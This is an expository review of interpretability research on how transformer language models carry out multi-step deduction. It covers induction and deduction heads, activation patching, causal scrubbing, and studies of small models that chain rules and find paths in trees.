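# How Language Models Carry Out Multi-Step Deduction: Premise Selection, Rule Matching and Rule Application

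## Deduction, transformers and the methods used to study them

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the starting statements are true. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often deduce conclusions from facts and rules that appear for the first time in the prompt. They learn the procedure from training on text rather than being programmed with it, and it is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures by measuring and altering the network's internal activity.

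The first evidence was behavioural. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained transformers, the type of network that most language models use, to answer true-or-false questions about rules written in English. The transformers reached 99% accuracy, but the researchers left open whether to call this reasoning. Accuracy is not enough to decide, because different procedures can give the same answers. To tell these procedures apart, researchers need a clear idea of the steps in a deduction and then a way to find those steps in the network.

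### The steps of a deduction

Take a prompt that states two facts, A and K, and three rules:

- Rule 1: A implies D.
- Rule 2: D and K imply E.
- Rule 3: F implies G.

The question is whether E holds, so E is the queried variable. E does hold, and proving it takes two rule applications, called hops. Applying rule 1 to A gives D, and applying rule 2 to D and K then gives E. Rule 3 is a distractor, meaning something in the prompt that isn't needed for the answer.

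Even the first hop involves several operations. Premise selection chooses which fact or facts to use next, here A. Rule matching checks which rules have all their conditions satisfied by the facts. Rule 1 does, rule 2 has only one of its two conditions met, and rule 3 has none met. Rule selection chooses one of the matching rules. Only rule 1 matches here, but if there were a fourth rule, "K implies M", two rules would match and this step would have to choose between them. Rule application then produces the conclusion, D, which is added to the facts and can serve as a premise in the next hop.

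The reasoner must also decide when to stop, at two points. In the second hop, after picking D, it must decide whether D is enough or whether it needs another premise (rule 2 also requires K). Once it has derived E, it should end the whole chain. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, treat the end of premise selection as a separate decision, alongside premise selection and rule selection. They made this division because, when they fed correct written proofs to four language models, most of the tokens that the models gave low probability were ones that carried these three decisions.

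The distinction between these operations is logical, and a network need not have a separate part for each or perform them in this order. The operations also depend on one another. K and A are both facts, but A is the one to pick first because it satisfies a rule by itself, so choosing a premise sensibly already depends on some rule matching.

Deduction can run in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies matching rules until it derives the queried variable. Backward chaining starts from the queried variable, E, finds a rule that concludes E, and checks whether that rule's conditions, D and K, hold. K is a fact, and D follows by rule 1 from A, which is also a fact, so E holds. Forward chaining can derive conclusions the query doesn't need, such as M in the enlarged problem. Backward chaining doesn't derive M here, but it can reach dead ends. Given a rule "F implies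 E", it might try to prove F, which nothing supports. The prompts of Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate forward chaining, while Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a small network that works backward from the goal.

"Premise selection" has a second meaning in automated theorem proving, where it refers to retrieving useful definitions and lemmas from a library that may hold hundreds of thousands of them. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) addresses this task.

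### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. For position *i* and layer ℓ,

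x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by dot product, and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys thus fix where the head reads from, and values fix what it carries over. In the example, a head at the end of the prompt might have a query that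 fits "rule whose conclusion is E"; the key at rule 2 would match it, and the value would bring that rule's content forward. (The query vector is a piece of machinery inside every head and has no special tie to the question in the prompt.)

A position can read only from itself and earlier positions. When the question comes last, as it does in most of the prompts in this research, the model's computations at the positions of the facts and rules therefore cannot depend on which variable the question names.

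The other part of each layer, the MLP or feed-forward part, processes each position separately. It can transform information already at a position but cannot fetch K from elsewhere in the prompt. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLPs than attention heads, and the imbalance persists in work on deduction. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, score only attention heads.

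The best-known type of head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying), so after "[A] [B] … [A]" it promotes "[B]". In small models the mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position the identity of the previous token, so the position of [B] encodes that [A] came before it. The induction head's query at the second [A] matches this information in the key at [B], and the head copies [B].

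Induction heads occur in large pretrained models as well as toy networks. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. If rule 1 is written as the pair "A D", an induction head will promote D when A appears again, which amounts to applying the rule. Rule 2, written "D K E", is harder to apply because E follows only when D and K both hold, and a head that matches a single preceding token would promote E after K whether or not D holds.

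### Silent and written reasoning, small and pretrained models

Silent reasoning takes place inside the network before it writes any token of the answer. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model puts its intermediate steps into text. With the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, a written proof for the example looks like this, where KB (knowledge base) lists the facts so far:

```
KB = {A, K}
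=> F(KB['A'], Rule1) => 'D'
KB = {A, K, D}
=> F(KB['D', 'K'], Rule2) => 'E'
```

Each operation now appears at a specific position in the text. The letter inside the brackets is the selected premise, followed by a closing bracket if premise selection has stopped or a comma if it continues. The selected rule and its conclusion come after the brackets.

Writing D down makes the task easier because D becomes an input token, so the second hop can start again at the first layer. In silent reasoning, the model has to hold D, or something that does the same job, as an internal activation and fit both hops into a single pass through its layers. Written reasoning still involves silent computation, however, because the model produces each token with a silent pass. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies one such pass in models that write short proofs. It analyzes the network just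 before the first token of the proof, when the model must already have located the right rule and the relevant fact.

The networks studied are either small transformers trained from scratch on one task or pretrained language models. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Researchers can hope to explain nearly everything that a network this small does. Pretrained models have learned from large bodies of general text and meet the deduction problem only in the prompt, usually after a few worked examples. *A Implies B* covers Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, whose names give their parameter counts in billions. These models are closer to the ones people use, but they have hundreds or thousands of heads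 that also do many other kinds of work, and they wrote correct proofs on this problem only 70% to 86% of the time. An explanation of a small model cannot be assumed to hold for a pretrained one, since *A Implies B* also reports that three-layer models trained on the same task blend the steps together more than the pretrained models do.

### Probes and patching

With some methods, researchers only observe the network. They can plot a head's attention weights and see, for example, that it reads from rule 2. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a piece of information from the activations at some position. Brinkmann and colleagues used linear probes to test whether their network joins the two ends of each branch of the tree into one representation. At the position of the branch's second token, the probe's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.11 before the first layer and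 1.00 after it, so the information is present after one layer. Probing doesn't show whether the network goes on to use that information, so researchers test this by intervening on the network.

The main intervention is activation patching, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. It uses two prompts that differ only in the thing under study. Suppose the model has written that it will use premise A and is about to write the number of a rule. In the clean prompt, rule 1 is "A implies D" and rule 3 is "F implies G", so the right token is "1". The corrupted prompt swaps the two rules, so the right token is "3". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first uses the clean prompt and saves the model's activations. The second uses the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the second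 but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved clean version. If this restores the answer "1", the component carries information that matters for the choice.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "1" minus the logit of "3". The subtraction cancels out effects that raise both logits equally, such as those of components that only detect that a rule number comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than probabilities, which respond unevenly to changes in logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), citing Zhang and Nanda, notes that measuring probability can also fail to reveal components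 that work against the right answer.

To compare prompts and models, researchers put the result on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 1 means that the patched run behaves like the clean one, and 0 that it behaves like the corrupted one. Values outside that range are possible. When clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score explodes, so Nguyen and colleagues discard pairs with a gap below 0.5 before they average.

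Patching can go in either direction. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency, that is, whether this component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests necessity, whether the behaviour breaks without it. Here is the calculation for one head, with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit difference | Score |
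|---|---|---|
| Clean | +5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with the head's clean output (sufficiency) | +3 | (3 + 3) / 8 = 0.75 |
| Clean run with the head's corrupted output (necessity) | −1 | (−1 + 3) / 8 = 0.25 |

The head restores three quarters of the gap in one direction and removes three quarters of it in the other. On Nguyen and colleagues' scale, a lower necessity score means a more necessary component. A head that made no difference would score 0 for sufficiency and 1 for necessity. Other papers use different conventions. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), a study of syllogisms, uses negative scores for the heads that help.

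The two tests can disagree for good reasons. If a second head carries the same information and can stand in for the first, corrupting the first head in the clean run might lower the logit difference only from +5 to +4, for a necessity score of 0.875, even though restoring that head alone recovers most of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda liken this to an OR gate. An AND gate, which is natural to expect for rule 2, gives the reverse pattern. If one head brings D to the point of decision, another brings K, and the corrupted prompt changes both facts, then restoring either head alone recovers little of the behaviour, while corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the deduction.

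The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch breaks the model and leaves "1" and "3" equally likely, the logit difference is 0. In the invented example, that gives a sufficiency score of 3/8, or 0.375, even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

A patching experiment can find only components that behave differently between the two prompts. Swapping two rules, for example, exposes components that track which rule says what, but not those that work the same way in both prompts. Each step of a deduction therefore needs its own corruption. Nguyen and colleagues change a fact to study premise selection, and change either the content of a rule or the premise already chosen to study rule selection. *A Implies B* changes the queried variable. The position of the patch distinguishes two kinds of head. Reading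 heads, which pick up information where it appears in the prompt, have an effect at the positions of the altered facts or rules, while decision heads have an effect at the position just before the choice. Researchers can also patch a head's query, key or value alone. If changing the question matters only through the value, the head reads from the same place whatever the question is, and only the content at that place varies.

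### Paths, ablations and causal scrubbing

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task, together with the flow of information between them. Scoring heads one at a time identifies the members of a circuit but not its connections, because patching one component affects everything downstream of it. Path patching tests a single connection by changing only what one component passes to another. Suppose a head at rule 1 and a later head at the end of the prompt both affect the final choice. Path patching can show whether the first head works through the second or has its own route to the output.

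The meaning of a connection depends on how the procedure is carried out. Kim and colleagues froze all the other activations, so that only the direct effect remained. Nguyen and colleagues did not freeze them, and they warn against taking their arrows from one head to another as direct links, because the arrows include effects that travel through other heads or MLPs.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned the technique into a test of whole explanations. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, replaces the activations on all other paths with those from an unrelated input, and measures how much the model's performance changes. They tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. On their scale, 0% means that the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means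 that it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The simple account scored 28%, and adding paths through first-layer heads that read from their own position raised the score to 49%. Induction heads are the most familiar mechanism in the field, yet the simple account left out more than two thirds of what they were doing in this small model, and the extended account left out about half.

Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, or to its average over many inputs, without a second prompt for comparison. It is useful for testing whether a group of heads matters to a task at all, particularly when compared with removing the same number of heads at random. But the later layers may never have received an output of zero in training, and some of the damage may come from that. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead replaces the component's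 activation with the one it has on another input, which keeps it within its normal range.

The method can also test more specific claims about what a component represents, since these imply that certain swaps should be harmless. Suppose a head's output at some point carries only the information "D now holds". Replacing it with the same head's output from a prompt with other facts and rules, at a point where D has also just become true, should not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, the head was carrying something else that the model needed. Brinkmann and colleagues used such swaps to check what each layer of their path-finding network contributes. They scored the outcome with a fraction of the same form as the patching score, in which 1 stands for the intact model's loss and 0 for the loss of a model that guesses at random.

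## How a small model finds a matching rule and copies its conclusion

An induction head can apply a rule that has one condition, as long as the rule appears in the prompt as a simple pair. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, built a task entirely out of such rules and traced how a tiny transformer solves it. Each problem lists five implications and asks whether a sixth follows from them. This is their worked example:

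```
C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E | A>F
```

The sign ">" means "implies", and the bar separates the rules from the question. To ask whether A implies F is to ask whether F holds when A is the only fact, so A is the first premise and F is the queried variable. The model must write out the whole chain before its verdict, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```
A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F - 1
```

Some chains end early. If the rules are E>F, C>K, B>C, A>B and D>E, the chain from A stops at K. The correct output is then "A>B, B>C, C>K, _>_, _>_ - 0", with underscores in place of the missing rules.

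To make a problem, Maltoni and Ferrara link six letters into a chain of five rules, break the chain by swapping a seventh letter into one of the rules, and shuffle the rules. They then turn half of the problems into positive ones by changing the target. With 20 letters to draw on, the number of possible negative problems is

P(20, 7) × 5 × 2 × 5! ≈ 469 billion,

where P(20, 7) counts the ordered choices of seven letters, 5 × 2 the ways to break the chain, and 5! the orders of the rules. The training set had 3,072 examples, so a model cannot get by on memory.

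The model is a cut-down version of nanoGPT, a small open-source transformer. Maltoni and Ferrara reduced it from six layers to two and from eight attention heads per layer to one, removed the MLPs, and doubled the width of the residual stream to 128 numbers. The resulting model has 144,384 parameters. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training examples and 1,024 held-out ones, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right.

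However, only about 20% of the small model's training runs converged within 250 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 80% for the full nanoGPT. Maltoni and Ferrara analyzed a few of the runs that did converge, so their account describes how such a model solves the task when it learns it, not what training usually produces. The account also depends on the model writing out the chain, because even the full nanoGPT only memorized its training set when it had to give the verdict alone.

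### Two layers, two searches

Suppose the model has written "A>" and must now produce B. The prompt contains the rule A>B, but at first the vector at B's position encodes only the letter B and that position. An attention head that queries for A would therefore attend to the A in the prompt and copy A instead of B.

The first layer fixes this by copying letters forward. In each rule of the prompt, its head copies the first letter two positions ahead, onto the conclusion, so that in A>B the residual stream at B's position holds both A and B. In the answer, the same head copies A one position ahead, onto the ">" that follows it. Maltoni and Ferrara checked that these distances depend only on position by averaging the attention weights over many prompts, which removes any link that depends on particular letters.

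The second layer searches for the matching rule. Its query at ">" encodes A, and so does the key at B's position in the rule, so the head attends to that position. The value there encodes B, which the head adds to the residual stream at ">", and the model outputs B. Maltoni and Ferrara call this step rule completion.

The model then writes a comma and has to begin the next rule, a step they call rule chaining. The first layer copies B one position ahead, onto the comma. The second layer's query carries B and matches the key at the B that begins B>C. This time the value carries B too, so the model writes B. After the next ">", completion starts again with B in the place of A. The pattern repeats down the chain:

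| The model has just written | Query | Second layer reads from | Key | Value | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A>" | A | the conclusion of A>B | A | B | B |
| "A>B," | B | the first letter of B>C | B | B | B |
| "B>" | B | the conclusion of B>C | B | C | C |
| "B>C," | C | the first letter of C>D | C | C | C |
| "C>" | C | the conclusion of C>D | C | D | D |
| "C>D," | D | the first letter of D>E | D | D | D |
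| "D>" | D | the conclusion of D>E | D | E | E |
| "D>E," | E | the first letter of E>F | E | E | E |
| "E>" | E | the conclusion of E>F | E | F | F |

Completion is the standard induction mechanism, and it needs both layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to do this kind of lookup.

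The search during chaining checks whether any rule begins with B. Without that check, the model could write B without searching, since the first layer has already put it at the comma. In the broken chain above, no rule begins with K, and the model has to write an underscore. The worked example is a complete chain, so it doesn't show how a failed search leads to the underscore. In the two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads that found no match attended to the first token and did nothing. This model could have a similar default, but Maltoni and Ferrara's account doesn't cover it.

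The second layer has only one head, so the same weights must perform both searches. After "A>B," the letter B has already appeared at the end of A>B in the prompt, at the start of B>C, and in the answer itself. The head must look only at the B that starts B>C. Since a new rule begins every four tokens, the position vectors can mark where each rule starts. When Maltoni and Ferrara translated the residual stream at the start of each rule into tokens, the comma ranked second, after the letter itself. The query also comes from a comma, so they suggest that the head may find the right B by matching "B plus comma" rather than B alone, but they didn't test this.

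In the terms of the previous section, chaining covers premise selection and rule matching, and completion covers rule application. In this account, the model writes the chosen rule's first letter and then uses that letter to find the rule again, instead of carrying a record of the rule from chaining to completion.

### The first letter and the verdict

This cycle doesn't cover the start or end of the answer. To start, the model needs the A from the question, which an attention link copies to the marker that opens the answer. To finish, the model has to compare the chain with the target.

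At the final dash, a link brings in F from the question. Other links run from the dash to the positions that hold the conclusions of the five written rules. That position is the conclusion itself for the last rule, and for the other four it is the comma just after the conclusion, where the first layer has already copied it for chaining. The model has to check all five because the target can appear after one to five rules.

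The evidence for this part is weaker. F came only third among the tokens decoded at the dash. The links became visible only after Maltoni and Ferrara lowered the display threshold for attention from 0.4 to 0.1 and averaged over the positive training examples. They also don't explain how finding F produces a 1 and failing to find it produces a 0.

The course of training suggests that the model has a separate mechanism for the verdict. In the run examined most closely, accuracy first jumped to 20% at about epoch 30. By then, completion and chaining were in place but worked well only for the first rules of a chain. By epoch 50 the model wrote every chain correctly but got the verdict right only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing. It converged at around epoch 65. Other runs showed the same two plateaus.

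### Decoding queries, keys and values

The table above lists letters, but queries, keys and values are vectors of 128 numbers. The logit lens is a simple way to turn residual stream vectors into letters. It applies the model's output decoder to the vector at an intermediate layer and shows which tokens score highest. It works well in this model, which has only two layers and uses the same weights to encode and decode tokens.

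This method doesn't work directly on a query *q* = W*x*, because the head's matrix W has mapped the residual stream vector *x* into different coordinates. In a model with a single head, W is a 128 by 128 matrix and typically has an inverse, but applying it to *q* would recover all of *x*, including everything the head ignores.

Maltoni and Ferrara therefore undo the multiplication only in part, with a truncated pseudoinverse. They start from the singular value decomposition,

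W = U Σ Vᵀ,

in which the columns of V are directions in the residual stream, the columns of U are the directions W turns them into, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … in Σ give the strength with which W passes each one on. They keep the *k* strongest directions, choosing *k* so that the share

s = (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₂₈)

reaches a set threshold. The truncated pseudoinverse is

Wₖ⁺ = Vₖ Σₖ⁻¹ Uₖᵀ.

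Multiplying this by *q* = W*x* gives Vₖ Vₖᵀ *x*, the original vector with the weakly transmitted directions removed. The output decoder can be applied to that vector, and the highest-scoring letter is taken as the information the query carries. Keys and values are decoded the same way, using their own matrices.

In the rule A>B, the residual stream at the position of B contains both letters. The decoded key there is A and the decoded value is B, so a query for A matches this position and retrieves B.

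Decoding the value as B is more informative than decoding the key as A. For queries and values, thresholds of 0.75 to 0.85 worked best and kept about 50 of the 128 directions. Keys needed 0.95 to 0.99, which kept about 110. A decoded key is therefore close to the full residual stream, and the logit lens already ranks A first at that position, so decoding the key as A adds little. In the decoded value, B ranks first even though A is the stronger letter in the unfiltered vector. Maltoni and Ferrara found the thresholds by experiment and leave setting them automatically to future work.

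Another reason for caution with queries and keys is mathematical. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the attention pattern depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. A change to the query matrix can be offset by a change to the key matrix, leaving every attention weight the same while altering the singular values of both matrices. A direction that looks strong in the key matrix alone may therefore matter little to the match.

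*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) avoids this problem by decomposing the product. But it notes that not every head works by testing a few directions. One exception is heads that detect identical tokens, which is the kind of task involved in matching A with A. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that singular vectors align with meaningful features, but only under some conditions.

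### Checks on new examples and on the weights

A single worked example may not be representative. In the expanded version of their paper, *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2026), Maltoni and Ferrara generated 4,096 new problems and measured whether the expected letters and links appeared. A rank of 1 means the expected letter scored highest among the model's 28 tokens.

| Average over the new examples | Rule completion | Rule chaining |
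|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention on the expected source | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Rank of the letter copied by the first layer | 1.072 | 1.011 |
| Rank of the expected letter in the query | 1.006 | 1.000 |
| Rank of the expected letter in the key | 1.040 | 1.015 |
| Rank of the expected letter in the value | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The attention figures are the most persuasive evidence. The rules come in random order, so the right source changes position from problem to problem, and a head that relied on position alone would often miss it. The model's simplicity also helps, because its second layer consists of a single head and almost everything that layer adds therefore comes from the expected source. In a larger network, other heads or MLPs could supply the answer while one head happened to attend to the right rule.

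All of this evidence is observational, because Maltoni and Ferrara used no patching or ablation. A direct test would be to replace the A that the first layer copies onto ">" with an E and see whether the model writes F instead of B.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence for completion in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer of the same design, with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, on a lookup task. The prompt lists item-label pairs, then repeats one item, and the model must give that item's label. This is rule completion, with items as conditions and labels as conclusions.

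Researchers used the model's weights, rather than its behaviour on sample prompts, to calculate how strongly each token and position attends to every other. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. In the second, a token attends to positions where the first layer has put a copy of that same token, and the model outputs the original token at that position. Since the calculation covers all tokens and positions, it describes the model's behaviour on any input, apart from some noise in the weights.

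They then studied a simplified version in which the layers place their results side by side instead of adding them together. Under idealized training conditions, they proved, learning can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Just three of the 19 numbers grew large in practice:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to its own item.
- β sets how strongly the repeated item attends to a label that carries a copy of that item.
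- γ sets how strongly the retrieved label counts toward the output.

When they trained only these three numbers, the model learned the task just as well and slightly faster. Matching and copying are therefore enough for the model to learn and perform a single lookup. The experiment involves no chaining and no verdict, so the only evidence for those parts of Maltoni and Ferrara's account is still their own observations.

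### What the fixed format makes easy

Every rule in Maltoni and Ferrara's task takes the same number of tokens, so first letters and conclusions always appear at the same positions. The model can memorize those positions. In ordinary text, it would have to identify the condition and the conclusion in each sentence.

This task requires little premise selection. The question supplies one fact, each rule has one condition, and the premise for the next hop is always the letter the model has just written. The model selects this premise by copying the letter to the position of a comma. The search matches only one letter, so it would not be enough for a rule with two conditions, such as "D and K imply E".

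The model also never has to choose between rules, because no letter begins more than one. This restriction matters. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained the same two-layer design to write paths through binary trees, it reached 99.7% accuracy going from leaf to root, where each node has one parent, but only 54% going from root to leaf, where a node can have two children.

Stopping is just as simple, because the problems are built so that a chain ends only at a letter that begins no rule. The model can keep applying rules until a search fails. The unused rules in a broken chain are also weak distractors, because the model never reaches their first letters as conclusions and so never searches for them.

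Writing out each hop also makes the task easier. Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on similar single-condition chains without written steps. Their models solved two-hop problems but failed to generalize on three-hop ones.

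## How a model chains several rules before writing anything

Writing out each hop helps only if the model can identify the first one. This is why Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model did much worse on paths down from the root of a binary tree than on paths up from a leaf. On the way down, the first step may already be a choice between two children, and the right one depends on where the path ends. To get the first node right, a model has to work through the path before writing anything.

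Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network chains several rules before writing anything. Its prompt lists the 15 edges of a random 16-node tree, each as a parent followed by its child. The prompt ends with the goal, which is always a leaf, followed by the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. An edge such as 4→8 works like a rule with one condition, "if 4 is reached, 8 can be reached". The root is the only fact, and the goal is the queried variable. A path can have up to 15 edges, so some problems need more steps than the network has layers.

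### Climbing one level per layer

The network works backward from the goal. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent to the position of its child, which then holds the whole edge. The parent's position can't hold the edge because the child comes later in the text, and a probe for the edge at the parent's position scores only 0.19. The same head copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where a probe for the goal scores 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

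The following layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head is an induction head in reverse. Given "[A] [B] … [B]", it retrieves [A]. Its query carries [B] and matches the key at the child's position, and its value retrieves the parent that the first layer stored there. In terms of rules, the head goes from a conclusion to the condition that would establish it, which is one step of backward chaining.

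Maltoni and Ferrara give an example tree in which the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. The prompt ends with the goal 9 and the root 4, and the four edges of the path stand in scrambled order among eleven others. At the last position, a six-layer network would proceed like this:

| Layer | Searches for | Finds | Nodes stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | the edge ending in 9 | 5→9 | 9, 5 |
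| 3 | the edge ending in 5 | 2→5 | 9, 5, 2 |
| 4 | the edge ending in 2 | 8→2 | 9, 5, 2, 8 |
| 5 | the edge ending in 8 | 4→8 | 9, 5, 2, 8, 4 |
| 6 | nothing further | – | 9, 5, 2, 8, 4 |

The climb reaches the root in layer 5, and the node found just before it, 8, is the correct one to write. The climb never visits the root's other child, 13. After writing 8, the network copies the goal to the new position as well and climbs again from there. The first layer only copies, so a network with L layers can climb at most L−1 levels, which is five here.

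The main evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ contributes only the node that lies ℓ−1 edges above the goal. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that share this node and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. For the first two layers, they could also identify the copying and matching directly from the weights. The MLPs make that analysis intractable from the third layer on, so the evidence for the later deduction heads comes mostly from the swaps.

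### Paths longer than the network is deep

On paths of more than five edges, the same swaps are still mostly harmless in the first four layers. In the last two layers, they make the network assign high probability to wrong answers, so the heads there must be doing something other than climbing.

The network merges partial paths. Some positions in the prompt hold nothing the task needs, either because the token is a comma or because an earlier layer has already copied its content elsewhere. The network uses some of these positions as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. The first layer copies a node into a register, and the next layers climb from that node just as they climb from the goal at the last position.

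The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so their climbs cannot depend on it. A register's starting node depends mostly on the register's position. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. A register's climb is useful only if the path to the goal happens to run through the nodes it has covered.

One of Brinkmann and colleagues' example trees has the nine-edge path 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, with the root first and the goal last. Climbing alone would get from 11 to 15 by the sixth layer, four edges short of the root, and the network would not know which of the root's two children to choose. Now suppose that one register started from 6 and another from 13. By the end of layer 4, each of the three positions has climbed three levels:

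- The last position has gone from 11 to 6.
- The first register has gone from 6 to 13.
- The second register has gone from 13 to 9, the root.

Layer 5 could copy the first register's path to the last position, and layer 6 could add the second register's path, covering nine edges in six layers. The example is idealized, since the registers will not always start from such convenient nodes. Maltoni and Ferrara also point out that nobody has yet worked out the exact circuit that merges the paths.

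There is good evidence that registers hold partial paths and that the network uses them. Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention pattern to work out which path each register should contain, then trained a probe to recover that path from the activations after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. They also replaced the register activations with those from another tree at points where the network had to choose between children. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. Even on long paths, the predictions did not depend on the registers alone.

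The network also has a fallback, a one-step lookahead that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The last two heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises that of its parent. These effects roughly cancel for most inner nodes, which are both parents and children, while the logits of leaves only fall. The heads skip the edge leading to a child of the current node, so that child's logit is not lowered, and it rises if the child has children of its own. The network separately lowers the logits of nodes already on the path.

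Favoring a child because it has descendants is a guess rather than a deduction, since such a child may not lead to the goal. It works best on long paths, which use up most of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches. Information about the current node's children also appears late, with a probe for it scoring 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left intact what the last two heads read from the registers and the children's positions, the network kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

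### A replication with cleaner data

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that other orders involve similar mechanisms with different registers. They also gave each node two tokens, one as parent and one as child, so the token itself shows which end of an edge the node is on.

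Maltoni and Ferrara retrained the same design with one token per node and found that the second token was unnecessary. They also fixed two problems in the released code and data. The code measured accuracy token by token, which is more lenient than requiring the whole path to be right. The data was biased because the generator built the path to the goal from random nodes and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. Every node off the path therefore had a lower number than its children, so any edge from a higher number to a lower one had to start on the path. A network could exploit this without following any edges.

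With these problems fixed, the network solved 99.9% of the trees, and Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed the backward climb. The bias mattered much more when the task was only to say whether the goal was reachable, not to write the path. Accuracy was then 80% to 90% with the bias and 50% to 60% without it.

### Doubling the distance at each layer

A transformer could climb faster than one level at a time. In the example above, suppose each node's position has stored its parent: 9 has 5, 5 has 2, 2 has 8, and 8 has 4. In the next layer, every position can read from its parent's position, so 9 gets its grandparent, 2, and 2 gets its own grandparent, 4. In the layer after that, 9 can read from 2 and get 4, which is four levels above 9. Each layer doubles the distance, so the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hops.

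Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that this works for a chain of induction steps. In their k-hop task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the final a leads to b in one hop and to c in two. They constructed a transformer that computes k hops with

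⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers and one head per layer. They also showed that no transformer of modest width can do much better, assuming a standard conjecture about distributed computing. The conjecture holds that machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings half that size.

Trained models followed the same pattern. Transformers with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, those with five on up to 8, and those with six on up to 16, the most that Sanford and colleagues tested. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the construction.

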